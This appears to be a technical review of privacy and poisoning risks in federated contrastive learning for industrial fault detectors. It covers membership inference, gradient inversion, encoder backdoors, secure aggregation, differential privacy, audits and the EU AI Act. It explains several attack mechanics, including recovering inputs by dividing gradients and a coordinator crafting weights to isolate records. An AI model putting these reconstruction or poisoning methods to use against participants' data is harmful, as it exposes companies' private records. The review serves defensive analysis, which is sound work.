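With ten participants and 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, FedMIA found 67% to 69% of the target's training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. At these rates, the coordinator in the example above would get about 68 correct matches and 10 false ones from the 10,000 recordings. When the data was split most unevenly among participants, FedMIA found more than 98% of training images, partly because a participant with few classes of image is easy to recognise from the labels alone. A plant with unusual pumps might stand out in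 a similar way.

These experiments used labelled images, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a contrastive loss. The coordinator could still calculate how a recording would change a contrastive encoder, but it would have to supply its own negatives, which would make the comparison less exact. In a federation of five, it would also have only four other plants to compare with, and FedMIA became more effective as the number of participants grew.

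### How gradient inversion works

Gradient inversion does not require a copy of the recording. The attacker, usually the coordinator, knows the model that the plant started from and the update it sent back. It looks for recordings that would have produced the same update:

1. It starts with random readings.
2. It calculates the update that a plant would have sent after training on them.
3. It compares this with the real update.
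4. It adjusts the readings to reduce the difference, and repeats the process thousands of times.

If $g$ is the real update, $X'$ the guessed recordings and $g(X')$ the update they would produce, the attacker solves

$$X^* = \arg\min_{X'}\; D\big(g(X'),\, g\big) + \alpha R(X')$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two updates. $R$ penalises guesses that do not look like real data, such as pictures full of random dots, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

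Simple division can sometimes recover a participant's readings from its gradients. In a fully connected first layer, every neuron receives every reading. If a neuron is active, the gradient for each of its weights is the matching input reading multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient for its bias (a constant added to its input) is the error signal itself. For example, if the readings are 0.3 and −0.7 and the error signal is 2, the gradients are 0.6, −1.4 and 2, and dividing the first two by the third gives back the readings.

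Adding a second example, with readings of 0.9 and 0.2 and an error signal of 1, brings the totals to 1.5, −1.2 and 3. Dividing the first two by the third gives 0.5 and −0.4, which match neither example. Much of the research on gradient inversion is about separating such mixtures.

### What changes under a contrastive loss

Attacks on image classifiers often recover the labels first. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) explains that *deep leakage* methods of this kind rely on a difference in sign. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the correct label has the opposite sign from the others. A contrastive encoder has no labels, so the attacker cannot use this difference. However, the attacker also has less to guess, and the division above does not depend on labels.

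The attacker can recover only the randomly altered copies of the data, which protects photographs better than vibration recordings. A crop may leave out most of a picture, but the milder copy in Dai and colleagues' fault detector is the original recording, rescaled and with slight noise added. Even a copy with shuffled segments would keep the frequencies within each segment, which could reveal how fast the pump was turning.

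The biggest difference from an ordinary classifier is how the loss combines examples. In a classifier, each example usually makes its own contribution to the gradient. Li, Gong and colleagues point out in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* that in contrastive training, each example's gradient depends on every other example in the batch, the group processed in one step. The attacker may therefore have to reconstruct the whole batch at once. A batch of 256 recordings, with 2,048 readings per recording and two copies of each, has about a million unknown numbers. An encoder with 500,000 weights provides only 500,000 equations, so many different batches could fit the update unless the attacker knows what the recordings should look like. Methods such as MoCo also use stored negatives from earlier batches, which the coordinator does not see.

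These arguments suggest, but do not prove, that contrastive updates are harder to invert. Two results that seem to contradict this used a different set-up. *See through Gradients* (2021) got its best reconstructions from a network first trained with MoCo v2, but the attack began by recovering labels, so the gradients appear to have come from a classification loss. The result matters most to plants that jointly fine-tune a shared contrastive encoder on labelled faults.

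Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *Random Client Selection on Contrastive Federated Learning for Tabular Data* as an analysis of gradient-based attacks on contrastive federated learning. But their attackers only multiplied model weights by a constant, and the study did not measure whether anyone could reconstruct data. A brief search found no results that settle whether gradient inversion works against federated contrastive encoders.

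### Is the practical risk overstated?

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, argue that it is. They reviewed and tested attacks on federated learning in general, and concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Most attacks in the literature assume that a participant puts all its data in one batch and takes a single training step. Under FedAvg, a participant takes many steps and sends only the total change. If it has $N$ examples, uses batches of $B$ and makes $E$ passes, the number of steps is

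$$U = \frac{EN}{B}$$

A plant with 20,000 recordings, batches of 250 and five passes would take 400 steps. Du, Hu and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes harder as the number of steps grows. In their experiments, attacks worked only early in training and depended heavily on details of the network's design. The attacks also missed fine detail in images, which is often the private part. Simple processing of the updates, such as coarser rounding, stopped the attacks with little loss of accuracy.

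Later attacks have overcome some of these limits:

| Attack | What it achieved | What the coordinator needs |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE, 2025 | Clearer images from updates based on 256 photographs | Similar data and knowledge of the training settings |
| Badiya and colleagues, 2026 | Better images from updates to a small share of the weights | Similar images and control over the network's design |
| VGIA, 2026 | Exact records from large batches of tabular data | Freedom to alter the weights it sends, and one training step per round |

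*GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an existing attack that produces noisy reconstructions of a participant's images. The coordinator runs this attack on similar images of its own, then uses the originals to train a second model to remove the noise. This improved reconstructions by up to 46% on one measure of how similar images look to people. The coordinator does not have to interfere with training, so the participants cannot detect the attack.

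Du, Hu and colleagues regard knowledge of the training settings as a strong assumption, because participants do not normally have to share them. But in a typical federation the coordinator sends out the training program, so it would know most of the settings. If the coordinator is a pump manufacturer, it may also have recordings from the same pump models.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studies LoRA, in which participants update only a small set of added weights, giving the coordinator less information for reconstructing their images. In the paper's attack, the coordinator chooses a network design with extra trainable weights that record where each part of an image belongs. On CIFAR-10, these weights improved the standard measure of reconstructed image quality by 10.14 decibels, reducing the squared error to roughly a tenth. The standard test used one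 labelled image and one training step, but the attack also improved reconstructions with larger batches and several steps. The extra weights made the model perform better, so participants would have little reason to object to them.

VGIA, introduced in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is the attack most relevant to factories because it works on tables of numbers. A person can see whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense, but may be unable to tell whether a row of sensor readings is real. VGIA includes a mathematical test that confirms when a reconstruction is correct.

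The coordinator gives many neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so that each responds above a different threshold. By comparing neighbouring neurons, it can isolate the records that fall between two thresholds. If the test shows that there is exactly one, division recovers the record exactly. If there are several, the coordinator moves the thresholds and tries again in the next round. It needs to know the range of values each reading can take, but it doesn't need similar data.

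VGIA would be easier to detect than GUIDE, because a plant that inspected the encoder would find many neurons with identical weights. Diana, Xu and colleagues assume that participants do not inspect the encoder and that each trains on all its data in a single step. Their attack targets prediction models that learn from known answers. An intrusion detector such as FeCo, which uses a small encoder and describes each connection with 112 numbers, looks like a more natural target than an encoder for raw vibration, but nobody has shown that VGIA works with FedAvg and a contrastive loss, both of which FeCo uses.

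Du, Hu and colleagues' argument still looks fairly strong for the pump federation if the coordinator only observes. None of the newer attacks has been shown to recover individual recordings after hundreds of contrastive training steps. The argument is weaker if plants send an update after every step, use small batches or accept encoders without checking them. It also does not extend to membership inference. More local passes, which make gradient inversion harder, made FedMIA more effective.

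### Designs that share more than weights

Some federated contrastive systems also share embeddings or similar vectors. An embedding usually comes from a single recording, so an attacker does not have to separate the effects of many recordings, as they would with an update.

In FedCA, a rival with a copy of a recording could compute the recording's vector and look for a close match in the shared dictionary of negatives. Random alterations and later training would make the match inexact, but this test could still be more direct than EncoderMI. Every participant receives the dictionary, so the threat is not limited to the coordinator.

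An attacker might also turn the vectors back into recordings. *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) reconstructed recognisable images from a network's internal outputs after as many as 42 convolution layers, without the original training data. Reconstructions were better from a MoCo v2 encoder than from a network of the same design trained with labels, because the contrastive encoder preserved more information about the image. FedCA's vectors come from the end of the network, so they probably contain less detail.

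Sharing vectors and weights together may reveal more than sharing either alone. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that reconstructions improved when the attacker matched last-layer features as well as gradients. In that experiment the attacker had to recover the features from the gradients, while a FedCA coordinator would receive similar vectors directly.

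Zhu and colleagues also tested a system that shares embeddings instead of model weights, and FedMIA identified only 3% to 4.5% of training images at the same low rate of false alarms. Even so, the system's image generator, which took the uploaded embeddings as prompts, produced images that closely resembled some of the originals. The low detection rate also does not show that sharing a dictionary is safe, because FedCA's vectors each describe a single example rather than serving as prompts for a generator.

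The class averages in Dai and colleagues' system hide individual recordings when a class contains many, but if a plant has only one recording of a cracked shaft, the average is that recording's embedding. Even without an attack, the list of classes may reveal to the coordinator which faults the plant has had.

Designs that share data directly between devices expose even more. In *Unsupervised Federated Optimization at the Edge*, nearby devices exchange embeddings or raw data to give each other more varied examples. That could suit machines owned by one company, but competitors who exchanged raw data would reveal what federated learning is meant to keep private.

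Embeddings can also reveal relationships between objects. *GCL-Leak* (Wang and Wang, 2024) studies contrastive learning on graphs, which represent objects as points and their relationships as links. The attacker sees the points' embeddings in a federated system and tries to infer which links were in the training data. If the points were a plant's controllers and the links were their network connections, a successful attack would reveal part of the network's layout.

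## Can updates be kept private and still be checked for poisoning?

With the methods tested so far, updates can only partly be kept private and still be checked for poisoning. Secure aggregation, the standard way to keep updates private, gives the coordinator the sum of the plants' updates and hides the individual ones. This blocks attacks such as FedMIA, in which a curious coordinator studies one plant's update, but it also blocks the poisoning check EmInspector, which has to run test recordings through each plant's encoder separately. Several techniques let a coordinator check hidden updates, but most check for size or distance, and a poisoned contrastive encoder can look normal on both.

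### How masking hides the odd one out

Before a round, each pair of plants agrees on a secret random number. One plant adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so these numbers cancel when the coordinator adds up the updates. Suppose plants A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 10 for one weight. A and B agree on 2, A and C on 1, and B and C on 1.

| Plant | Real update | Mask | What the coordinator receives |
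|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2 + 1 = +3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The coordinator still gets the right average, 5. Without masks it would have noticed that C's update was more than three times as large as the others, but the masked values 5, 2 and 8 hide this. Real systems draw the secrets from an enormous range and let the totals wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked number reveals nothing about the real one. If a plant drops out during the round, the others help the coordinator remove its leftover secrets.

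Masking does not hide the sum of the updates. Participants still receive the averaged encoder and can attempt membership inference as before. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) also cite earlier research in which a coordinator learned about participants by comparing sums from many rounds with different members. A malicious coordinator can get around the masking by sending different encoders to different participants, so Ma and colleagues suggest that participants compare fingerprints of the encoders they received.

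Adding masked numbers is easy, but robust aggregation also has to sort and compare them. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that even comparing two hidden values takes a lot of computation, because the program must do the same work whatever the values are. If it stopped early on easy comparisons, its behaviour would reveal the values.

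Their own system leaves the updates visible to the coordinator, which rejects those that point in an unusual direction and publishes a proof that it followed the agreed rule. At the scale they tested, the proof takes minutes to produce and check. It protects a plant from a coordinator that secretly drops its updates, but doesn't prevent the coordinator from studying them.

### Proofs that an update is small

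Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, found a way to enforce a size limit on updates that the coordinator cannot see. RoFL uses commitments, which fix a number without revealing it, like a sealed envelope whose contents the sender cannot change. It also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. A round has four steps:

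1. The coordinator announces a size limit.
2. Each plant trains its encoder and, if necessary, shrinks its update to fit.
3. The plant sends its masked update in the form of commitments, along with a proof that the numbers inside respect the limit.
4. The coordinator checks the proofs, rejects any update that fails and unmasks only the sum of the rest.

The limit can apply to each weight separately or to the update's overall length, calculated the same way as an embedding's. The table gives the overhead for an update of about 262,000 weights, which is about 1 MB unprotected.

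| Cost per round | Limit on each weight | Limit on overall length |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's computing time, powerful machine | 154 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Participant's computing time, weaker machine | 477 seconds | 514 seconds |
| Coordinator's computing time per participant | 19 to 20 seconds | 19 to 20 seconds |
| Data each participant sends | 51 MB | 75 MB |

These requirements grow in proportion to the number of weights. ResNet-18, a common image encoder, has about 11 million, so a proof would take a powerful machine nearly two hours. That would be impractical on a phone but manageable for a company that trains once a week.

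RoFL can save time by checking only a random selection of weights, which the coordinator chooses after the participants have sent their commitments. This cut the participant's time from 154 seconds to 9. If a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its weights, checking about 3,700 weights leaves a one in 100 million chance of missing it. An attacker who breaks the limit in fewer weights is more likely to escape detection, and the shortcut does not work for limits on an update's overall length.

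Later systems deal with participants who disrupt the protocol. In RoFL, a participant that sends inconsistent masks can force the coordinator to abandon the round. Armadillo excludes such a participant and still produces the sum. In simulations with 1,000 participants, it took 37 to 55 seconds per aggregation, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for an earlier system, ACORN-robust. But Ma and colleagues tested it only on updates of up to about 16,000 weights, and it needs a committee of 512 participants to help with the unmasking, so five companies could not run it as designed.

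EIFFeL, another system in their comparison, may suit a consortium better. Each participant splits its update into pieces and shares them with all the others, who check it together. The work per participant grows with the square of the number of participants, so EIFFeL is impractical for thousands of phones but may be practical for five companies. It can also check conditions other than the update's size.

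### Why a small update can still be poisoned

A size limit does not restrict an update's direction. With a limit of 5, the coordinator would accept both (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which have the same length but point at right angles to each other. An update can also stay within the limit while changing many weights slightly. Changing each of 262,000 weights by 0.001 gives a length of only about 0.5.

An attacker can also spread a backdoor over many rounds. Suppose the backdoor requires a change of length 3 in the shared encoder, each update is limited to length 1, and the attacker is one of five equally weighted plants. The attacker can move the average by 0.2 per round, so it needs about 15 rounds if honest training reverses little of the change.

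Lycklama and colleagues measured the strengths and weaknesses of size limits, using models trained on labelled images. Without a limit, one attacker among 30 or 40 participants planted a backdoor in a single round by greatly enlarging its update. A limit stopped this attack and also held back an attacker that took part in every round and tried to change how the model classified common images.

The limit failed when the same persistent attacker targeted rare images, such as a 7 written in the European style. The backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. Adding an artificial trigger to common images made them behave like rare ones and raised attack success by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10.

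Success also depended on the share of attackers among the participants in a round. On digits, attacks on common images almost always failed when that share was 6.6% or less, but succeeded more than half the time when it was 26.7%. One dishonest company in five is a share of 20%, which falls between those two figures.

Lycklama and colleagues still recommend limiting the size of updates, partly because an attacker is unlikely to take part in round after round when the coordinator picks participants from a huge pool. That reason does not hold for a company consortium, and in BAGEL, attackers got past a defense that combined a size limit with added noise by attacking in every round.

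*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions proofs that go beyond the size of a participant's update and show that it carried out a training step correctly. These would stop a dishonest plant from substituting its own training objective, but the plant could still train correctly on false recordings.

### Running other checks on hidden updates

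A consortium could divide the coordinator's job among several servers. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which participants encrypt their updates so that the servers can decrypt results only by working together. The participants also multiply their updates by a shared secret number, which disguises any intermediate result that the servers decrypt. For example, if three distances between updates are 2, 3 and 10 and the secret number is 7, the servers see 14, 21 and 70. They can tell which distance is smallest without learning its real value.

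PRoVeFL can run Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust this way, and the updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. It ran up to ten times faster than ELSA and up to 100 times faster than Prio, two earlier systems that also split trust between servers. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) describes a version of FLTrust for two servers.

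Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to set up servers that users can trust not to collude. A consortium of competitors might find this easier than a phone maker would, because rival companies could each run a server. The harder problem is that Krum, trimmed mean and FLTrust all failed to stop backdoors in contrastive encoders even when the coordinator could see everything, so running these defences privately would not make them effective.

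EmInspector would be more useful, but running a whole encoder on encrypted weights takes far more computation than comparing distances. The plants could instead run a set of public test recordings through their own encoders and send only the embeddings. A dishonest plant could then submit a poisoned encoder but produce its embeddings with a clean one, unless it had to prove that the embeddings came from the encoder it submitted.

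*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) includes a related kind of proof, only about 200 bytes long, that an update has changed the model's embeddings. It is meant to catch participants who collect a reward for doing almost no training. Nobody seems to have adapted such a proof to detect poisoned contrastive encoders.

**Small groups.** A coordinator can also average updates in small groups and look at each group's average. Suppose six plants form two groups, with updates of 2, 3 and 10 in one and 3, 2 and 4 in the other. The coordinator sees averages of 5 and 3, so it can tell that the first group is unusual but not which plant is responsible. *SAFELearning* (2021) measures how far each group's average is from the current shared model. As long as the distances vary too much, it keeps replacing the farthest group's average with the shared model, which also discards the updates of that group's honest members.

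Larger groups give more privacy but also dilute a poisoned update. Five plants could form only a group of two and a group of three. If the coordinator colluded with one member of the pair, it could subtract that member's update and recover the other's exactly. SAFELearning also searches for updates far from the others, the approach that fails against contrastive backdoors. Comparing the groups' embeddings might work better, but mixing a poisoned encoder with clean ones could weaken the similarity that EmInspector measures.

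**Trusted hardware.** Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, designed to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The plants encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can read them. The chip signs a statement identifying the program the enclave is running, and each plant can verify that statement before sending anything. The enclave could run EmInspector on each plant's encoder, release only the average of those that pass and delete the rest.

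Encrypted aggregation inside an enclave looks like the best technical fit for a contrastive federation, and the overhead may be modest. *Novel Federated Graph Contrastive Learning for IoMT Security* (2025) describes FedGCL, a malware detector for medical devices that combines contrastive training with this kind of aggregation. With 5 to 15 participants, it required about 10% more computation and reached 98.9% accuracy after 20 rounds. Those figures do not measure how well an enclave would catch a poisoned encoder.

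Companies that use an enclave have to trust the chip maker. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves several times, and physical access to the machine would make this easier for a coordinator. Running a check inside an enclave also doesn't make it more accurate, so the IPBA and HPE attacks would probably still get past EmInspector.

Participants can test the averaged encoder without weakening secure aggregation, because they receive it anyway. Each plant runs its own recordings through the new encoder and votes on whether to accept it. BaFFLe, which *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) lists among existing backdoor detectors, relies on participant feedback. The plants have better test data than the coordinator, including real recordings of their own faults. But a well-made backdoor would still pass, and a dishonest plant also gets a vote. The plants could also use DECREE to search the encoder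 for a trigger, but encoders poisoned with IPBA passed that test.

### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits how much any one record, or any one participant, can affect the finished encoder. It does this by adding random noise during training. Let $M$ be the training process, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in only one record or one participant. For any set $S$ of possible encoders, the guarantee is

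$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, adding the record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an attacker starts with an even chance of guessing whether a recording was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, the attacker can be right at most 73% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and 52% when it is 0.1. When $\varepsilon$ is 5, the limit is above 99%, which is hardly any protection.

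Record-level privacy protects single recordings but does not hide facts that thousands of a plant's recordings share, such as the normal speed of its pumps. Participant-level privacy protects the plant's data as a whole, which is closer to what a company wants to keep from competitors.

The same guarantee limits backdoors. Suppose training without the attacker has a 1% chance of producing an encoder that responds to the trigger. With participant-level privacy and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a dishonest plant can raise this chance to at most about 2.7%. Record-level privacy is much weaker against poisoning because, at the same $\varepsilon$, each false recording multiplies the maximum increase by about 2.7. Five false recordings allow a factor of 148, and attackers normally use hundreds. A dishonest plant can also leave out any noise it was supposed to add itself.

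Participant-level privacy costs far more accuracy when there are few participants. The coordinator typically limits each update to a length $C$, averages the $n$ updates and adds noise to every weight. If the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of $C$ per weight, the noise in the average has a total length of about

$$\frac{C\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. For an encoder with 262,000 weights, the noise is about 0.05$C$ with 10,000 participants but 102$C$ with five. No honest update can be longer than $C$, so in a federation of five the noise would overwhelm what the encoder learned in that round. Some of the noise averages out over many rounds, but each round also weakens the privacy guarantee. Large fleets have another advantage, because picking participants at random strengthens the guarantee.

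Record-level privacy is more realistic for five companies, since each can spread the noise over thousands of recordings, but contrastive training makes it harder. The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient before adding noise, on the assumption that one record affects one gradient. In a contrastive batch of 256 recordings, changing one recording can affect all 256 gradients, so the noise might have to be up to 256 times as large. Li, Gong and colleagues pointed out this dependence and propose limiting the contribution of groups of examples instead.

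*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) proves, for a simplified training problem, an upper limit on how much noise can reduce performance and a lower limit, which holds with high probability, on the error in reconstructed data. Doubling the noise doubles the guaranteed error but quadruples the possible loss of performance. The paper's own defence adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that training still moves in roughly the right direction. It is designed to stop reconstruction and does not address backdoors.

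A brief search found no accuracy figures for federated contrastive training with either kind of differential privacy. The nearest evidence is Qian and colleagues' tests of FLAME, which adds limited noise. The noise barely affected clean accuracy but did not stop the backdoor. Noise light enough to keep an encoder useful may therefore be too light to remove a backdoor.

### What partners can check where the data sits

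The partners can also use checks that make it harder to get false data or altered software into the federation, though these work best against outsiders. The table gives examples of what each check could catch and how a dishonest member might defeat it.

| Check | What it can catch | How a dishonest partner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming who joins and who owns them | Fake participants, one owner with two memberships | It is a real company, so it passes |
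| Sensors and gateways that sign their recordings | An intruder who alters readings on the network | Shake the pump and let the sensor sign the false reading |
| Signed training software | An intruder's or supplier's altered program | Run another program and submit the result, unless trusted hardware confirms which one ran |
| Local data validation | A contractor's tampering, broken sensors | Skip the checks or lie about the results |
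| Random audits | Altered updates, suspicious recordings | Prepare convincing false recordings in advance |
| Site tests before release | A loss of accuracy, known triggers | Keep the trigger secret |
| Rollback to an older encoder | Damage from a recent attack | Start poisoning before the oldest saved version |

Audits are the most promising of these against a dishonest member because they give an outsider access to the data. Before each round, a plant could send the coordinator a digital fingerprint of its recordings, software and random settings, followed by a commitment to its update. An independent auditor would later choose a round, visit the plant and repeat the training. The fingerprint would stop the plant from replacing its recordings before the visit, and RoFL's commitments could stop it from changing its update while keeping the update hidden from the coordinator.

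If each round has a one in ten chance of an audit, a plant that cheats in ten rounds has a 35% chance of not being audited in any of them. If it cheats in 30, the chance is 4%. The auditor would have to allow for small differences between training runs, which leaves some room for a subtle attack. A plant that trained honestly on false recordings would also pass the repeat test, so the auditor should also check the recordings with a method such as DIFT. The members would have to let an auditor see data they joined a federation to avoid sharing. This is a sketch, and nobody seems to have tested such an audit on a contrastive federation.

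The sites can hold back a new encoder until each has tested it, then run the old and new detectors side by side for a few weeks. If the attacker uses the trigger during that time, the old detector may report a fault where the new one reports a healthy pump. This check fails if the old encoder is itself poisoned, or if the attacker waits until the sites switch the old detector off.

To roll back, the coordinator has to keep signed copies of earlier encoders, and each plant has to keep the classifiers that match them. RoFL starts the next round before it has finished checking the proofs, and rolls back one round if a proof fails. A hidden backdoor could take months to discover, so a consortium would need much older copies, ideally from before the suspect joined. If the suspect was a founding member, there may be no clean copy. With secure aggregation, the coordinator also cannot tell what an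 expelled member contributed, because it received only the sums of the members' updates.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against poisoning only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components.

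In July 2026 the European Union postponed this duty through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

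The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, which is normally the company that develops it and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A plant does not become a provider just by joining a federation. Many fault detectors will probably not count as high-risk, because the amendment excludes AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A detector that only helps schedule repairs would probably be exempt, while one that shuts down a pump before it leaks toxic gas might not be.

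The amendment also removes most AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. According to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), machinery counts as high-risk only if the AI has a safety function and the machine is in a category that requires outside assessment. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

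Even where the duty applies, it does not clearly cover attacks by a dishonest partner. A consortium member has permission to send updates, so it may not count as an "unauthorised" third party, although the Act's list of attacks does not depend on who carries them out. The Act also describes model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components, and it is unclear whether that includes a malicious update sent during joint training.

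The amended Act requires a provider that builds a high-risk detector on someone else's encoder to have a written agreement with the supplier. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and either side can be fined for not having one. Suppliers of free, open-source components are mostly exempt. If the coordinator is the supplier, the agreement could require it to disclose who trained the encoder and which poisoning checks it ran.
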